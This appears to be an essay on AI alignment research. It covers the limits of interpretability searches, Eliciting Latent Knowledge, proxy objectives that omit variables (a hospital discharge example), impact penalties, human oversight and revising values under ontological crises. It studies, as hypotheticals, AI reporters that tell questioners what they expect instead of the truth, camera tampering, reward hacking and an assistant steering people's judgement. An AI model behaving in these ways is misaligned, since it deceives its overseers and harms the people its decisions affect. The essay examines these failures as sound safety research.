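A common way to look for a concept inside a network is to train an *alignment map*, a function that rewrites the network's internal activity in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the concept. Researchers test the map by running the network on one input, replacing the values of the concept's coordinates with those from another input, and checking whether the output changes as it should if those coordinates represent the concept. The proportion of correct outputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

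Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that aligning a network with an algorithm can be far too easy. Under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is always a map that aligns the two perfectly, even if the network solves the task in a completely different way. The main assumptions are that each layer of the network preserves all the information in its input and can still lead to any output.

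They then tried networks that could not do the task. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good language model completes with "Juana". The algorithm they looked for checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't doing the giving. They searched for it in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the versions with 160 million and 410 million had learned the task. Yet when the map was a flexible neural network, it reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random.

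In a simpler task, a network had to determine whether two pairs of items either both matched or both failed to match. The most complex maps scored over 80% on an untrained network. An untrained network cannot contain a learned concept, but its activity preserves information about the input, and a powerful enough map can compute the rest. Someone who wrote down precise rules for phlogiston could probably use such a map to "find" them in a network that had never learned any chemistry.

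Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave a philosophical version of this warning when defending their paper *Beyond World Models* against its reviewers. If researchers may choose any level of abstraction, they can describe any phenomenon as a world model after the fact, and no one can refute the claim that an AI has one.

A natural remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used only linear maps, the accuracy followed the 410-million-parameter model's actual performance much more closely as the model learned the task. But networks may store some concepts in a non-linear form, which a linear map could miss. The dilemma in their title is that a weak map may overlook real concepts while a powerful one finds concepts everywhere, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose between them.

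Researchers can partly check a counterpart by testing it on new cases. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. So if researchers find a counterpart for loneliness, it should also work for people whose records they didn't use in the search. They could also use the same map to search for a counterpart to an invented concept of similar complexity. If they find one just as easily, their search has taught them nothing about loneliness.

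A method that doesn't require researchers to name a concept in advance has a similar weakness. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. A language model then describes each feature from the text that activates it, and researchers score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

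Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them with automated interpretability metrics. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smaller models. As a control, they replaced the code for each word with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

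One likely reason is that a random network still responds the same way each time it receives the same word. A feature that is active only on the word "candle" is easy to describe and would get a high score, although the network has learned nothing about candles. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but features in random models stayed tied to one or a few words. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a randomised network. That comparison can rule out a false discovery, but it can't show that a feature of a trained network corresponds to anything in the world.

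### Why not ask the AI?

These searches may be needed even if an AI can talk, because its answers may be a poor guide to its model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine people using an AI that predicts what cameras will show to find actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The AI's model would include the tampering, and people would want to get this information out of it.

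The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. Engineers train a *reporter* on cases where people already know the answer. The reporter is an extra component that answers questions by using the AI's internal state. Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* works out from the AI's model whether the diamond is there and puts the answer in human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera footage would believe. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that this kind of training does not favor the truth over whatever the questioner thinks is true.

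A human simulator could also answer questions about phlogiston fluently. If asked how much phlogiston charcoal contains, it could reply that charcoal is very rich in it and repeat the reasons chemists once gave. A direct translator would have no quantity to report. If eighteenth-century chemists had graded the answers during training, they would have marked the translator down for this, and training would have selected the simulator.

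The same problem arises when an AI's model omits something real. An AI with only telephone records could still tell a woman that her father sounds lonely if it modeled well enough what she would conclude from his calls. An AI can therefore be expected to answer fluently about a concept whether its model contains a counterpart to the concept, omits it, or represents only people's mistaken beliefs about it.

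*ARC's first technical report* describes the central difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals, many of which tried to make the human simulator fail in training. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a simulator's answers should depend only on what a person could see. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would be varied and detailed, but they would not translate anything in the AI's model.

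A more promising proposal, from *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, is to make a second network predict the footage using only the reporter's answers. A human simulator ignores most of what the AI has worked out, so its answers would lead to worse predictions whenever a person would misunderstand the scene. This resembles the conditional mutual information test, with the reporter's answers in place of the daughter's judgements.

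The proposal assumes that a direct translator exists and can express the AI's model in human terms without losing anything. No such translation exists for a mistaken concept. Training might even teach the reporter to use the concept's words for something else. If the reporter has to say whether a ghost is content or restless, and nothing in the AI's model corresponds to ghosts, it could improve the second network's predictions by using the two answers as a code for wet and dry soil. The answers would then be informative about the soil, but they would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value.

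### Accurate predictors with the wrong world model

An AI's model can predict very well and still lack a concept of something real. One transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without Newton's force. People who take such a model as the standard of what exists might wrongly conclude that any concept missing from it is mistaken.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a much simpler world. A marker sits on a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays where it is, and moving off either end is illegal. After training on sequences of moves, every type of network they tried chose a legal next move 100% of the time. They then trained each network a little further on a new task in which the correct output depended only on the marker's position, and checked whether the network gave the same output for different sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale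 where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78.

This method avoids some of the problems with alignment maps because it looks at how a network extrapolates from a few examples instead of what a map can extract from its activity. It also shows that a network can have a perfect record of choosing legal moves without distinguishing the three positions in the middle, because, as in Othello, the legal moves don't depend on the whole state. Someone who cared about which of those three positions the marker was on might search the network for it, find no clean match, and wrongly conclude that the position wasn't real.

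Keeping only the most accurate of several AIs can also mean discarding the one that represents a concept most precisely. When Liu and colleagues gave their transformer only the two most recent positions, the force could be calculated from its internal activity by a linear formula with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, that figure fell to about 0.9, while the measurements of the orbit's ellipse could be calculated with an R² of 0.998. The transformer with the longer history also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors than calculating a force from two.

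The figure of 0.9 also doesn't settle whether force is missing, because a researcher with a strict threshold would say it was and one with a looser threshold would say it wasn't. Liu and colleagues add that this kind of search works only if researchers already know what to look for. Physicists could look for force because Newton had told them what it was. Nobody has an equally exact formula for loneliness, so a failed search for it is harder to interpret.

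The case for treating a missing concept as mistaken is stronger if the AI also predicts well in situations where the concept should make a difference. For force, one such situation might be a spacecraft firing its engine halfway through an orbit. Positions from before the burn would mislead a model that fits one ellipse to the whole history, but a model that calculates forces from recent positions could pick up the new orbit almost at once. For loneliness, the situation might be the weeks after someone coaches the father to sound cheerful on the telephone. An AI that had learned only from his calls would probably expect him to keep going to his card game, and his absence would be evidence that its model was missing something.

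## What should happen to values attached to an omitted variable?

A value attached to an omitted variable should stay as it is. Some richer, accurate model contains the variable, so the person's utility function gives every state of that model a number. For example, a daughter might assign utility 0 to her father being lonely and 1 to his not being lonely. An AI with only telephone records can't tell which number applies, but that is a gap in its model, not in her utility function. The same is true even if nobody can ever find out what the variable was, as with a man's last thought before he falls asleep.

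Until someone improves the model, the AI still has to choose between actions. As a stopgap, it can average over the missing variable. If 70% of fathers with a certain history of calls are not lonely, the AI can score that history at 0.7. This score is fine as a prediction but goes wrong when the AI uses it to decide what to do, because the AI's actions can change what share of fathers with that history are lonely.

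### Sending everyone home on day 3

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to schedule discharges, and values each case at −(days in hospital + pain), where pain is the patient's rating from 0 to 10 after going home. Half the cases are mild and half are severe. Doctors send each patient home once the pain is down to 2, which takes three days for a mild case and seven for a severe one. The average stay is 5 days and the average pain is 2, so the average value under current practice is −7.

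The AI's model includes the length of stay but not pain, so engineers survey past patients and give each length of stay the average score of the patients who stayed that long. Past patients discharged on day 3 had pain of 2, so the AI predicts a score of −(3 + 2) = −5 for discharging everyone then. But only patients with mild cases used to leave that early. Severe cases sent home on day 3 have pain of 10, so discharging everyone then brings the average pain to 6 and the score to −9.

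| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −(3 + 2) = −5 | −(7 + 2) = −9 | −7 |
| Everyone leaves on day 3, as the AI predicts | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Everyone leaves on day 3, in fact | −5 | −(3 + 10) = −13 | −9 |

The survey describes patients whom doctors chose to discharge on day 3, but the AI applied it to patients whom the AI itself would discharge on day 3. To marginalize pain out correctly, the engineers would need the average pain if every patient were discharged on day 3, an average of 6.

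The AI would do worse than the doctors even with the correct average. Suppose a severe patient's pain falls by 2 points a day between day 3 and day 7, while a mild patient's stays at 2. Keeping everyone an extra day then lowers the score by one point for the longer stay and raises it by one point for the lower average pain, so any common discharge day from 3 to 7 scores −9. The doctors score −7 because they can tell who is ready to leave, which an AI can't do if its model includes neither pain nor any other sign of severity.

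A stronger optimiser would go further and send people home on the day they arrive. Past patients had pain of 2 however long they stayed, so the AI's score is in effect −(days + 2), which is highest for the shortest stay. But no past patient left that soon, so there is no evidence that pain would still be 2. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of language models. Early on, higher scores go with better answers, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data behind the scoring, where a higher score no longer reliably means a better answer.

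### When is leaving something out bound to do harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how general the problem in the hospital example is. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, a stand-in utility function that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

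If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their illustration is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, that revenue and engagement start at 3, and that diversity and well-being start at 6. Utility is then 18. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the robot can raise utility at first, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the robot continues until revenue and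 engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

The general result requires *compactness*, which means that for any level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous, meaning that optimising it will push utility down to any given level, however low, if the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough.

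Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proviso matters. In his example, happiness x and beauty y each have a floor of 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximises only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both started at 3, total utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops the robot from giving up any more beauty. The theorem therefore does not imply that a given proxy will leave people worse off than they were. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies fail for such functions in much the same way.

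The theorem also assumes that increasing any attribute uses resources, so neglecting one always frees resources for the others. But some valued things help each other. If good pain relief gets patients walking sooner, an AI that counts only days in hospital has a reason to provide it. The theorem is a poor guide to such cases but a good one when the missing attribute competes with those in the proxy, as comfort does with early discharge.

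Researchers dispute how likely a serious failure is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimisation the developer's utility can fall as the proxy rises, and that this plausibly happens by default, though the theorem gives no probabilities.

### Adding the variable, and weighing it correctly

The most direct response to an omitted variable is to add it to the model. If nurses record each patient's pain every day, the AI can learn to do what the doctors do and score −7, or better if it notices things the doctors miss. For this to work, someone must know what is missing and have a way to measure it.

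It also requires the right weight. Suppose the AI now minimises days + w × pain, where the hospital's own w is 1. An extra day for a severe patient adds 1 to this total and removes 2w. If w is less than one half, the AI sends severe cases home on day 3, and the score is −9 again, even though pain is in the model. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off differently than people do. Suppose there is a state worth η or less to people in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Then some proxy of this kind will drive human value down to η or below when an AI optimises it without limit. One of their examples is a restaurant AI that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction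 completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues stress that the result doesn't establish how often training would produce such a proxy.

When the variable is hard to measure, developers may be tempted to reward something that usually leads to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how even a small reward of this kind can do a lot of damage. In its main example, an AI that gets slight credit for reaching a useful intermediate state earns the most reward by staying there, so it never reaches the goal that made the state useful. Similarly, an assistant that gets a little credit for every telephone call might keep the old man on the phone and never arrange a visit.

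If nobody is sure what is missing, the hospital could first send 20 randomly chosen patients home on day 3 and phone them afterwards to find out how they are. On average, each would do 2 points worse than under current practice, so the trial would lose 40 points in total, whereas moving 1,000 patients to the new schedule would lose 2,000. But the callers have to ask the right questions. Asking only about readmission might reveal nothing about pain, while "How have you been?" could bring up a problem that nobody had listed. Trials are of little use for harms that take decades to appear or that nobody can undo.

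### Limiting what the AI changes

An AI might also protect an unmentioned attribute by leaving it unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value and the proxy scores the other attributes as the person would with those values fixed. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 each, while revenue and engagement could rise to about 3.7 each. The total would be about 19.5, which is above the starting 18 but below the possible 20.

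It is hard to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising change in general. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed measuring an AI's impact by how far the likely states of the world differ from what they would have been without the AI. But an AI can only estimate these differences for the variables in its model. Suppose the hospital's model records that a patient received a painkiller but not which one. If the AI switches everybody to a cheaper drug that barely works, nothing changes in the model, so the penalty is zero.

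A penalty on the variables the AI does have can still help indirectly by keeping the AI close to established practice. If the AI may shorten a severe patient's stay by at most one day, the patient goes home with pain of 4 and scores −10 instead of −9. The rule limits the damage to one point instead of four, but it would also limit the benefit if shorter stays were a good idea.

Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard the AI optimises. They point to *quantilizers*, a design by Jessica Taylor that picks at random from the best-looking fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the top one. Whether this works depends on where the errors are. Their railway example has four settings of two switches. The AI values three of them as people do, but ranks the fourth, in which two trains crash, above the rest. An optimiser would always choose the crash, and a quantilizer picking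 from the top half would choose it half the time. With 1,000 settings and one such error, a quantilizer picking from the top tenth would cause a crash only 1% of the time. In the hospital example, though, the AI ranks every earlier discharge of a severe patient above every later one, so nearly all of its top-ranked options are bad and picking among them at random is not much safer.

### Keeping people's judgement in the loop

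People who can perceive the missing variable can keep judging it while the AI handles the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a person who checks the world at regular intervals and then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee, since even a short run could cause an enormous loss in an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy.

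The prospects improve if the robot lowers one attribute only to raise another. The person should then choose the attributes with the greatest *sensitivity*, which is how much utility a small increase brings for the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the person should mention revenue and engagement. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and the person should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves the outcome at each step if the robot doesn't change the world too fast for the person to respond. If the robot can also hold unmentioned attributes fixed, repeated checks lead to the best feasible state.

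All this relies on a person knowing how much the missing attributes matter in the present state of the world. But a discharged patient's pain begins at home, where the doctor does not see it. The AI can also influence that person's judgement, as when an assistant coaches the father to sound cheerful. Checks may come too late. If pain surveys arrive once a month and the AI discharges 100 severe cases on day 3 between surveys, the patients have lost 400 points before anyone can object.

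The AI can also *defer*, leaving a decision to people when it may depend on something the model lacks. If it defers on every case, the hospital returns to −7, with no harm done and nothing gained. To defer selectively, the AI has to recognise which decisions are risky. Human employees do this fairly well. A manager told to shorten stays would not send patients home in agony, even if her instructions never mentioned pain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's objective to a contract, which can never cover everything and depends on a surrounding structure to fill the gaps. They propose research on how to build AI that can use that structure as people do. Such an AI would need to know what people generally care about, and a model that omits pain lacks some of that knowledge.

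### Preparing for variables that nobody has named

Side-effect limits and deference can start before anyone has identified the missing variable, but the AI then needs some basis for judging how much its model may leave out. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem, which Steele and Stefánsson call *limited awareness* in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). For example, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the officials who chose it over imported coal did not consider climate change because the idea was not available to them.

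Awareness can grow by *expansion*, when someone thinks of a new possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones, or by *refinement*, when someone realizes that an old possibility divides into more specific ones. Adding pain to the hospital's model is a refinement because "goes home on day 3" divides into going home comfortable and going home in severe pain.

The best-known rule for revising beliefs when this happens comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It keeps the old possibilities in their old proportions. If A and B exclude each other, then

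P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards. Suppose the hospital's AI thinks that a patient has a 60% chance of recovering at home and a 40% chance of coming back. It then learns that some patients move to a hospice, and gives that a 10% chance. The other chances shrink to 54% and 36%, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø also assume that an agent's ranking of gambles does not depend on which acts it is considering. This resembles the claim that learning about a new variable is no reason to change what one values.

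The main objection is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man whose partner claims to be working late but is then seen entering his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to the two simply being friends, and this change in the ratio is reasonable. Refinement can have the same effect. A filmgoer may realise that her enjoyment of tonight's foreign film will depend on how difficult its language is. She expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller and not a comedy.

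The hospital is a case of this kind. The AI might at first have given odds of nine to one that a severe patient sent home on day 3 would do well. When it learns about pain, and that doctors were keeping the patients in the most pain in the hospital, those odds should fall sharply. Reverse Bayesianism would preserve those odds, along with the error that made early discharge look attractive.

Defenders can reply that "does well" means something different once pain is considered, so the probability of the old proposition has not changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, but they accept that the rule may hold in the narrower setting Karni and Vierø had in mind, where newly discovered states always exclude the old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed the theory in another way, by letting a discovery rule out states the agent had thought possible. Steele and Stefánsson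 conclude that there is no general rule for revising beliefs when awareness grows.

They are more optimistic about preparing for growth that an agent expects. A policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere can add a *catch-all* to her list of outcomes, standing for those that she cannot yet describe. She may prefer to go ahead given every outcome that she can describe, and still decline because of the catch-all. For a refinement, the catch-all divides a single outcome. The hospital's AI could split "everyone goes home on day 3" into "and otherwise they do as earlier patients did", worth −5, and "and otherwise they don't", which it might put at −13. If the second has probability p, the plan is worth

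−5 × (1 − p) − 13 × p = −5 − 8p

This is worse than the current −7 when p is more than one quarter. An AI that sees at least that much chance of an unpleasant surprise should leave the schedule alone, even if it has no idea what the surprise would be.

The agent needs some basis for choosing p and the −13. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to represent an agent's beliefs about discovering unknown consequences, together with a utility for them. Steele and Stefánsson read Karni and Vierø as taking that utility to express how much the agent likes being surprised, but would rather base it on experience, such as how the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out. That seems better for an AI that acts for other people, since its own taste for surprises is irrelevant. But Steele and Stefánsson's method for working out an agent's attitude to a catch-all requires some outcomes that the agent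 regards as fully described, so it fails if the agent suspects that an unknown property divides every outcome on its list.

Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle called *Awareness Reflection*. If an agent expects to change only by becoming aware of more, its present probabilities should equal the ones it expects to have afterwards. They ask why anyone would distrust a person exactly like herself but aware of more. They also consider a matching principle for preferences. Suppose engineers have extended the hospital AI's model ten times, and the scores of drastic plans fell by an average of 3 points each time. The AI should then expect its score of −5 for early discharge to fall to −8 at the next extension. Under the matching principle, it should already score the plan at −8 and keep to current practice.

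The principle does not apply if something besides awareness changes, as when a person expects to take a mind-altering drug. Retraining an AI to include pain in its model may also change what it pursues, which would make its later preferences a less reliable guide. A nurse who already knows about pain differs from the AI in other ways too, and may know less than it does about how many beds the hospital will need next week. The argument therefore gives the AI a reason to accept her judgement on which patients are in pain, but not on the whole schedule.

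## What should happen to values attached to a mistaken concept?

When pain was missing from the hospital AI's model, engineers could add it, and the hospital's utility function then scored every discharge. A similar fix wouldn't work for the farmer who wants her ancestors' ghosts to be content. An AI that learned everything about her land, her family and her own mind would still have no ghosts in its model, so her utility function would have nothing to score. Even complete knowledge of the facts wouldn't settle what, if anything, should be valued in place of the ghosts' contentment.

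If the farmer cared about the ghosts only as a means to something else, the facts can settle what she should do. If all she wanted was a good harvest, she should learn about rainfall, dig irrigation channels and forget the ghosts. *Terminal values*, which are things a person wants for their own sake, are harder. If she wanted her dead grandmother to be content because she loved her, she has no further purpose by which to judge a replacement value.

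### A method that always finds a replacement

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) tries to make the choice automatic. He uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent replaces its world model and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. For example, an agent might have to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model represents as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer specifies what to aim for. A programmer could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build agents care about the outside world, and an agent might manipulate its own readings.

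His method applies to models with a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the resulting state. T₀ˣ is the old model's table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and A₀ is its table of probabilities for each reading in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model.

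A map φ translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes in the other direction, though it need not be an exact inverse. If the maps are good, the agent can use either model to predict the effects of actions in the other. For example, it can translate its present state in the new model into the old one, work out an action's effect there, and translate the result back.

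De Blanc measures how far such predictions go wrong with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P ‖ Q). It is 0 when the approximation Q matches the true probabilities P, and infinite when Q rules out something that can happen under P. He looks for the pair of maps that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over all actions. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, but the tables don't multiply in that form, and the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

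De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The second column below gives the best map, φ, from ten runs, and the last column shows what the same map would imply for a different goal.

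| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The sensors guarantee this because if φ mapped the new cell 5 to any old cell except 4, the old model would predict that the agent can't see the right end when it can, and the divergence would be infinite.

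The last column is harder to defend. In the old corridor, cell 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different cells, and the old goal doesn't determine which one the agent wanted. The method gives full value to the cell next to the right end and half to the third cell from the left, because that split makes the predictions agree best.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A more basic limitation for mistaken concepts is that minimisation returns the best available map even if that map is poor. Suppose that in the farmer's old model, offerings make the ghosts content and withholding them makes the ghosts restless. Content ghosts always bring a good harvest, and restless ones a bad harvest. In her new model, the soil is equally likely to be wet or dry whatever she offers, and wet soil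 brings the good harvests. The best φ maps "wet" to "content" and "dry" to "restless" with certainty, since any other map predicts the harvest less well. The method would therefore have the farmer value wet soil for its own sake, as she once valued her grandmother's contentment.

The only sign of a poor match is the minimum, which is about 5.5 bits here and would be 0 for a perfect match. An engineer could reject any map above some limit. But the minimum is a sum over every state and action, so a limit that suits one pair of models won't suit another, and a high sum doesn't show whether the concept is mistaken or just missing from the AI's model. De Blanc's formula also has no way to "gracefully fail" when no good translation exists, which Demski wants a system to do in his post on *The Pointers Problem*. He would prefer this to follow from how people define the system's target rather than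 from an extra rule.

### Rescue and rewinding

*Rescuing* a value means carrying it over to whatever in the corrected world model best fills the old concept's role. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues for doing this by default. In its example, people value warmth in the world for its own sake. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but picturing fast particles gives these people no sense of warmth. Some conclude that heat was an illusion and that nothing in the universe deserves the feelings they had about it. Others conclude that heat was there all along and consists of moving particles, much as a sock consists of woven threads.

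People who say that there is really no such thing as heat are claiming both that heat is not a basic constituent of the world and that only basic constituents could be worth caring about. Physicists can establish the first claim, but no experiment can establish the second, which is about value. Arbital rejects the second claim and argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter can therefore keep that preference after learning what heat consists of.

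If people insisted that warmth is basic, their concept of warmth was mistaken. Rescuing the concept means giving up that claim and keeping the others, such as that warmth melts ice and flows from hot things to cold ones. The motion of particles fits these remaining claims quite well.

Arbital concedes that no one is logically required to do this. Imagine one agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth and another that values the motion of particles as people once valued warmth. Each is offered a pill that would give it the other's values. The first refuses because it sees nothing to gain from caring about warmth. The second also refuses, because it expects the world to be colder if it stops caring. Both are *reflectively consistent*, meaning that neither wants to change its values. A confused person who wants only to be consistent could become either kind of agent.

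The argument for rescue therefore appeals to people who are still confused and still have the feelings. It relies on their judgment of whether it would be sensible to become an agent whose utility is zero everywhere. This is persuasive because the reasoning that would lead them to stop valuing warmth would also lead them to stop valuing happiness, on the ground that happiness is only neurons firing. The argument is weaker when only one concept is mistaken. A farmer who stops caring about ghosts still cares about her children and her land, so the prospect of valuing nothing gives her little reason to find a replacement.

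The advice that people *should* rescue their values could also be circular, because "should" may itself need rescuing if people take it to refer to some irreducible property of rightness. Arbital replies that people who rescue "should" will afterwards judge that they were right to do so. That is true, but people who gave the word up would be no less consistent.

Rescue works less well when the value comes from a theory. Suppose people had believed in caloric and had decided that this fluid made warm things good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they might look for the closest thing to it, perhaps electricity. Arbital recommends *rewinding* to the feelings they had about warmth before they adopted the theory, and attaching those feelings to the motion of particles. Which thing is closest also depends on how you compare them. Electricity resembles caloric in seeming like an invisible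 fluid, but energy and entropy come closer to filling caloric's role in physics.

A more realistic example is a woman who believes that acts are good because God commands them, and who then stops believing in God. She could despair, look for the most godlike being she can find and obey it, or go back to what she felt about kindness and cruelty before she had a theory of them. All three responses are consistent, but according to Arbital, a confused person might reasonably find going back to those feelings the most appealing. The theory depended on a factual mistake, and it would have to change more than the feelings would to fit a world without God.

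Rewinding is impossible when the mistake is inborn. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who evolved to obey a Hive Queen and to feel that she knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier feelings to return to. They might decide to accept commands from a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows more.

A theory does not need revising if it never depended on a factual mistake. For example, Alice believes in private property and is troubled to learn that her body constantly exchanges atoms with air that belongs to everyone. She did not base her view on false beliefs about atoms, so she can keep it and accept that the atoms she owns change from one breath to the next.

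The hardest cases are good principles that people based partly on mistaken beliefs. Opposition to slavery drew on the Christian belief that God created all souls equal and loved them equally. Someone who thinks this belief is false, and who discards every value that was based on a factual mistake, might have to give up equal rights. But people are bad at constructing moral theories, and keeping every theory that can be made to fit the facts would preserve many incoherent or cruel ones. Arbital leaves open how much to keep. It considers letting one person look at the outcome of each policy and reject any that horrifies them, but notes that an ancient Greek might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little for glorious death in battle.

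### When one concept becomes several

People who value warmth might count the heat of both chilli peppers and a fireplace. Once they learn that the two have nothing physical in common, they could go on valuing both, or decide that they never meant the peppers. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls such cases *model splintering*. In *“Generalised” models*, he applies the idea to moral categories such as honour as well as to the models of physics.

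A simplified version of his main example shows why the old cases can't settle the new ones. A robot sorts red cubes from blue eggs, and its owner wants it to collect the red cubes. Suppose it gives an object w points for being red and 1 − w points for being a cube. A red cube then scores w + (1 − w) = 1 and a blue egg scores 0, whatever w is, so you couldn't work out w even from watching the robot sort a million of these objects. A red egg would score w, so the earlier cases don't determine its score.

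Human values can be indefinite in the same way. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, and describes his preferences as strong but underdefined. He could be loyal to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia without ranking them. When Croatia declared independence in 1991, he had to choose. If he had never formed a ranking, even a careful interviewer could not have discovered one in 1985.

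For this reason Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not spelled out from preferences that are not yet determinate. An AI can ask about unstated preferences. If preferences are indeterminate, people first have to work out an answer, and the AI should be cautious in the meantime. The robot could, for example, set the red egg aside. Armstrong also suggests that AI systems should watch for when reasonable extensions of an old goal start to disagree, and should become more conservative when they do. This seems better than de Blanc's approach to the third cell of the corridor, which used a fit between predictions to settle something the agent had never decided.

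### Values explained by ghosts

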